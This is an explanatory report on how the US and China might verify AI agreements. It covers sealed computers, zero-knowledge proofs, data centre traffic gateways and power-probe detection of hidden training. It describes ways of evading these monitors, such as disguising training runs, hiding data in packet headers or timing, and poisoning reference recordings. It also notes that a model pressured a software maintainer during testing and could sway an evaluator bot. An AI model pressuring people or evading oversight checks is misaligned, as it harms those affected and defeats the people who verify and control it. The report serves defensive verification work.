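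None of this helps when the host is a rival state, which has the machine, skilled engineers, plenty of time and a strong motive. Proof that the processor is in a particular data centre does not protect the model if the rival's security service guards the building.

The damage would depend on who hosts the test. If the inspecting country hosts it, it could forge an attestation and trick the developer into sending its weights to an unsealed computer. If the developer's country hosts it, the weights stay at home, but the host could read the tester's questions. That loss is less serious, because the tester can write new questions, whereas the developer can't recall stolen weights. But the host could also make up the score, and the inspector would have no way to rule that out.

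Ansari argues that hardware for checking treaties only has to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, not prevent it. That is enough to protect the score, because the inspector can reject a result if someone has opened the machine. But if someone steals the weights, the developer would learn of the theft from the broken seal and have no way to undo it.

The two countries could guard the machine together, perhaps in a third country. They would have to begin well before the test, because a key extracted a month earlier would still work. Choosing the processor at random from a large stock shortly before the test would make such an attack harder to prepare. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and warned that replacing them might take years.

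### Who holds the signing keys

Even a perfectly guarded machine relies on its manufacturer. AMD, Intel and Nvidia each hold the root keys that certify their own processors. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, users have to trust that AMD put no back door in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, has no exploitable flaws in its security firmware and distributes authentic certificates. A company that misused its root keys could certify an ordinary computer as a sealed one, and nobody could tell from the certificate.

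All three companies are American, so a Chinese developer would have to consider that Washington might secretly order one of them to issue a false certificate. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but Britain's secret order to Apple and the NSA's role in Dual EC make the worry plausible. Chinese-made processors would give the Americans the same worry, much as neither side would trust an information barrier that the other had built alone.

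Running the test on one machine from each country would make the result harder to fake. The two scores should match, so a cheat would have to corrupt both machines. But this wouldn't protect the weights, because the developer would have to load them into both machines, and either one could leak them.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the warhead comparison, the tester would rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chipmaker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the tester's question and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights and that question. Checking the proof takes seconds at most. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that do this, and others that prove how a developer trained a model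 or that a model achieves a claimed result on inputs an auditor chose.

Producing the proofs is the expensive part. The review gives these costs, which come from different hardware and security settings and are only roughly comparable:

| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| A claimed result on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
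| One step of fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |
| Writing an answer | 124 million | At best 0.34 seconds per token |
| Writing an answer (figure from the company Attestable) | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |

At the first rate, 1,000 prompts would take more than nine days on one chip. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one prompt to a trillion-parameter model would take about 17 hours, assuming the chip had enough memory. At Attestable's much higher figure of 53 tokens per second, proving a 1,000-token answer would take about 19 seconds. That speed would make proofs practical for many tests if other systems can match it on larger models.

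The proofs have limits that faster chips won't remove. The developer sees the question because it has to run the model on it to produce the proof. Most of these systems also round the model's numbers to suit the mathematics, so the proof applies to the rounded version, which may not be the one customers use. Making the proof inside a sealed computer would combine some strengths of both methods. A host that broke the seal could read the secrets but still couldn't fake an answer from the committed model.

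### What a narrow answer leaves out

Besides protecting the weights, short answers could help with hacking tests, where the tester normally learns about real flaws. A sealed computer could report that the model broke into three programs out of ten without revealing how. The tester would learn how dangerous the model was but gain nothing to use in an attack. This would separate evaluation access from use access more reliably than a promise would. But if the details disappear when the machine shuts down, nobody can fix the flaws. The parties could agree to send the details only to the software's makers, but they would have to arrange that in advance.

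The bigger difficulty is that testers often don't know what they are looking for. They notice an odd answer and change their questions to investigate it. They can't do this if the test returns only an agreed yes-or-no answer. During AISI's tests in July, Mythos 5 put pressure on a software maintainer, which the exercise wasn't designed to measure. A count of solved exercises would not have shown this.

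Testers could in principle explore inside a sealed computer by running one small experiment after another, but both sides would have to approve the code each time. At the pace of the 2024 trial, approving 20 experiments would take about nine hours. Each request would also show the developer what the testers suspected. Scher and Thiergart point out that good tests may involve fine-tuning a model or studying its internals, and that specifying in advance what code testers may run and what they may see would be complicated. For such work they suggest putting inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust, which gives them more freedom but brings back the risk that they will remember too much.

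They also propose an "evaluations bot", an AI system that would examine the model inside the sealed environment and report only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The idea is more practical than it was in 2024 because AI agents can now work through long technical tasks. But each government would want to know who had trained the bot and whether the tested model could persuade it to report favourably. Checking the bot would require another evaluation, which would raise the same disputes about access.

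### What the auditing proposals recommend

Recent proposals for auditing AI companies rely more on vetted people than on sealed machines. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the model. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and grey-box access would suit a significant increase in ability. They would consider white-box access when a model's abilities change drastically, when the decision to release it depends on the test, or when privacy technology makes such access safer.

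Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels, roughly the best of current practice, as a baseline for all advanced developers. They say the leading companies should soon move to the next level, at which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Only some members of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Fewer people could then leak it, but the rest of the team would have to accept conclusions they can't check.

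Brundage and colleagues' main staffing concern is conflicts of interest. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Charnock and colleagues add background checks and limit each person's access to the information their job requires. These measures can exclude people with obvious conflicts, but they are less likely to catch a trained intelligence officer with a clean record.

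The results need protection too. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. Redaction would be the hard part between rival states, because the developer's government would want to remove anything that helped an attacker, and those passages may contain the evidence for the inspector's conclusion.

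The Federation of American Scientists objects that Executive Order 14409 makes the head of the NSA both standard-setter and judge in the American government's own reviews. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But Beijing would hardly regard a laboratory under contract to the Pentagon as a neutral inspector.

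## Checking an AI agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China have not publicly agreed to inspect each other's AI models or data centres, and neither government has publicly proposed it. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The White House fact sheet didn't define "incident".

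The two governments published separate accounts of the deal. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese release carried in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless here, but inspectors would need a single agreed text. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a position that would be hard to reconcile with allowing foreign inspectors into American companies.

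Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would not give either government access to the other's models. After the meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It isn't clear whether officials held the separate round of the dialogue due that month.

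Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, includes Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It would be very hard to check, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other.

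Public statements also leave out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even an honest alert would disclose sensitive information. Suppose an unreleased American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test. A warning would help Chinese engineers limit the damage, but it would also reveal to Beijing that the model existed and what kind of network it could get into. Washington might therefore delay the warning or leave out useful details, and Beijing would be unable to tell whether a month without alerts meant that no accident had happened or that one had been concealed.

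### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have gone much further than the governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of AI research. Because the members wouldn't trust each other, verification is a key part of the plan.

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published a more cautious paper by 12 authors from China, the United States and elsewhere. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to ask how the two countries could turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, that could complement each other. They present none of these as ready to use. They write that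 the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.

The emphasis on checkable claims seems right. An inspector could in principle check a claim that a particular data centre trained no new models in March, but not a promise to keep AI under human control. The American inspectors at Votkinsk succeeded partly because they only had to determine whether a missile was an SS-20.

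Shih and colleagues also want research on verification methods that both countries can trust. That would require both governments to involve the right people, which they have not always done. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

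### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Suppose the two countries agreed that certain data centres could run existing models for customers but not train new ones. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check this using hashes, the short fingerprints that also identify software in a sealed test. They build on earlier ideas, including the "digital perimeters" in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The check would go like this:

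1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway computes a hash of each batch of data and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The host keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the host must deliver the matching data to a protected facility.
4. The facility hashes the data again and checks that the result matches the earlier hash.
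5. The facility reruns the computation to confirm that the declared model gives the recorded answers, then checks whether the work was allowed. The inspector learns the result without seeing the data.

As with the randomly chosen rooms in a chemical weapons inspection, the host has to keep every batch in order. If a fraction $p$ of the batches hide something and the inspector checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

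$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If 2% of batches hide something, an inspector who makes 150 random checks has a $1 - 0.98^{150}$, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. The same 150 checks would work about as well for a billion batches as for a million. If the host cheats in only 0.1% of batches, the inspector would need about 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of catching it.

These figures assume that the facility recognises every bad batch it receives. The inspector is more likely to find a bad batch when the host has a lot to hide. The weights of a secretly trained model would fill many batches, but instructions for attacking a particular program might fit in one. If that were one batch in a million, the inspector would need about 3 million checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

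#### Doing without a trusted chip

A host could also try to hide data in details that the hashes don't cover. Each packet of internet data has a header containing some numbers that the sender can choose freely, and a host could choose them to spell out a message. It could also encode a message by sending packets slightly early or late. The gateway therefore replaces those numbers with random ones and evens out the timing.

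Neither side would trust a gateway built by the other, just as neither would trust the other's sealed boxes for checking warheads. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey's conclusion that no single technique can give enough assurance that a highly capable adversary hasn't tampered with a chip. Their design avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust.

The host protects itself with an optical splitter, a passive part that divides the light in a fibre between two cables and runs no software. The splitter gives the host a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspector. The host can then recompute the hashes from its own data and confirm that nothing else went out.

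The random numbers come from a "coin-flip" protocol. In a common version, each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and add them together. Neither side can change its number after learning the other's, so the sum is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. Each side can also timestamp the hashes itself as they arrive, so neither has to rely on the other's clock.

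#### What nobody has built

The gateway is still only a specification. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That is cheap for arms control, but their design leaves several harder tasks to others.

Guards or cameras would have to ensure that no cable or radio bypassed the gateway and that nobody carried out a drive. Someone would also have to build the protected facility and find a reliable way to rerun the computations, which is difficult because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same output twice. For this stage, Cankaya and colleagues point to work on confidential computing with attestation. The design may therefore need jointly trusted chips in the facility, though not in the gateway, and the 2025 attacks on sealed hardware would again be a concern there.

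The gateway also can't stop a secret training run, though it can make it hard to get the results out through the cables. It does nothing about a data centre that the host never declared.

The records would also create a risk, because the host must keep them for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues put the packaging around each token of a streamed answer at about 200 bytes, so a data centre that produced a million tokens a second would add about 17 terabytes a day to the records. A large company could afford the storage, but the archive would contain its customers' private conversations, which would make it a target for hackers, as a store of encryption keys would be. The gateway would be a target too, because in the layout Cankaya and colleagues illustrate, it handles traffic that the data centre has already decrypted, much as Vodafone's switches did in Athens.

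### Identifying a chip's work from its power supply

Inspectors could also look for the training run itself. Chips report their own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads those figures and could replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped an external probe called a Rogowski coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. The coil picks up the magnetic field that the changing current creates, and they recorded its signal 10 million times a second.

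The study used 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program that learned from these recordings could distinguish training, inference (running a finished model to get answers) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not among its examples. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip periodically stops to update the model's weights, which it doesn't do during inference. The chip probably spends much of each update waiting for data from memory, so it draws less power.

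Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways. For each disguise, they tested one detector that had learned only from the ordinary recordings and another that had also learned from the other three disguises.

| Disguise | Detected using ordinary recordings only | Detected after learning the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting each update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
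| Slowing down the training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing small, partial updates with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The last disguise uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and so needs only very short updates. Gargiulo and Kulp raised its detection rate to 98–100% by adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update. But they designed the rule after finding that this disguise worked, so it may do worse against an untried one. The disguises also reduce the cheat's training speed by 28% to 69%. At 69%, a three-month training run would take nearly ten months.

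*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the approach. Its monitor learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single H200 chip. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips would get about three false alarms every second.

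The main weakness is the reference recording, which inspectors have to make on the host's own chips. A host could compromise it with a brief period of secret activity while the inspectors were recording. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. An inspector who tested it with undisguised training might not discover the problem, because the monitor still recognised that kind.

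An honest mistake can have a similar effect. When Kimpson left idle time out of the examples of permitted work but kept it in the recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. A test with undisguised training did expose the fault in that case.

Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Neither shows how well the method would work on thousands of chips training one large model together. Even with a perfect detector, inspectors would learn only that training was taking place, not whether a company was making a translation program or a better hacking tool.

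#### The probe as a spying device

An inspector might learn more from such a probe than the agreement allowed. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover models' designs and weights, and to reconstruct what users had written. Gargiulo and Kulp did not try to extract a model with their own probe. But a host would have to worry about recordings that inspectors took home, because someone might later find a better way to analyse them. Soviet officials had similar questions about CargoScan's magnetic tapes.

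In the experiment, detection worked almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. A host could therefore limit the danger by insisting on a much slower instrument, which would lose most of the fine detail. Someone would still have to measure how much of a model's design remained visible at that speed. Alternatively, the two sides could put the probe in a sealed box that reported only "training" or "no training", but they would again have to agree on who would build it.

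### Published Chinese models and closed American ones

Gargiulo and Kulp didn't need permission to run the models in their experiment, including Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, because the developers had published the weights. Anyone who downloads such a model has white-box access to it. CAISI tested DeepSeek's published models in 2025 without needing an inspection agreement.

Chinese testers can't do the same with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights secret. They can get black-box access at most, and Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from even that. Some American companies do publish weights, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, but American testers can generally see much more of China's leading models than Chinese testers can see of America's.

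If Washington asked for inspections, Beijing could reasonably point out that Chinese companies already publish their models' weights, and ask for access to American models in return. Brookings lists both open models and China's access to American ones among the issues the dialogue needs to address. Washington could answer that Chinese companies publish weights for commercial reasons, and that doing so also creates risks. Bessent complained in November that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. An agreement about safeguards would be of little use for a model whose weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards.

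The American advantage also disappears for models that haven't been released. A Chinese company can keep its strongest model private while publishing a weaker one, and an American company can use a new model internally for months before selling it. An agreement on the most dangerous systems would have to cover unreleased models, and neither government can currently test the other country's.

The openness could also be temporary. If American officials used tests of published Chinese models mainly to justify new restrictions, Chinese companies would have a reason to stop publishing their models. The United States would then lose its deepest access for evaluating a rival's models, which it now gets without giving anything in return.

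### Starting with satellites and interviews

The gateway and the current probe would both put equipment that a rival had built or helped design inside a data centre. Satellite monitoring doesn't require any equipment on site. An H200 uses up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can need about 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly the average demand of tens of thousands of American homes. The construction of a site that size, with its power lines and cooling equipment, is hard to hide.

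Each government could declare its data centres above a certain power capacity, and the other could compare the list with its own satellite images. Both countries already photograph each other's territory, so the checking itself would reveal little new information. The arms control agreements of 1972 are a good precedent. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's.

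Satellite images can't show what the chips inside a building are doing, and a country could spread its chips among many smaller sites. Interviews could fill part of that gap. A large training run involves many people, including engineers, data suppliers and the staff who keep the chips running. An inspector could ask 20 of them separately what they had worked on in a particular week and compare the answers with the company's records. Twenty people would find it difficult to tell the same false story, especially when they don't know which details the inspector will ask about.

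Interviews are riskier than satellite images, however, although they don't let inspectors copy model weights. A Chinese engineer might expect the security services to learn of anything he said, and an American engineer might have a company lawyer in the room, so either may say very little. An intelligence officer posing as an inspector would also meet a rival's best engineers and see which of them seemed unhappy. The two sides could agree on the questions beforehand and let an official from the host country attend, but this would make employees less candid.

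The main argument for starting with these methods is that they already exist, so inspectors could begin within months. The gateway is only a design, and the current probes have been tried on one chip at a time. The existing methods would also suit the cautious approach that *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls "AI safety in parallel" and describes as modest and pragmatic.

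Weak checks could be worse than none, because a government that believes its rival is complying may lower its guard. This is a good reason to keep the first promises narrow. For example, the two countries could agree to give notice of any new data centre above 100 megawatts, which satellites can help check, and postpone a ban on certain kinds of training until they have better instruments to check it. The list of sites would also help with checking that ban, because inspectors can only install a gateway or a probe in a data centre they know about.
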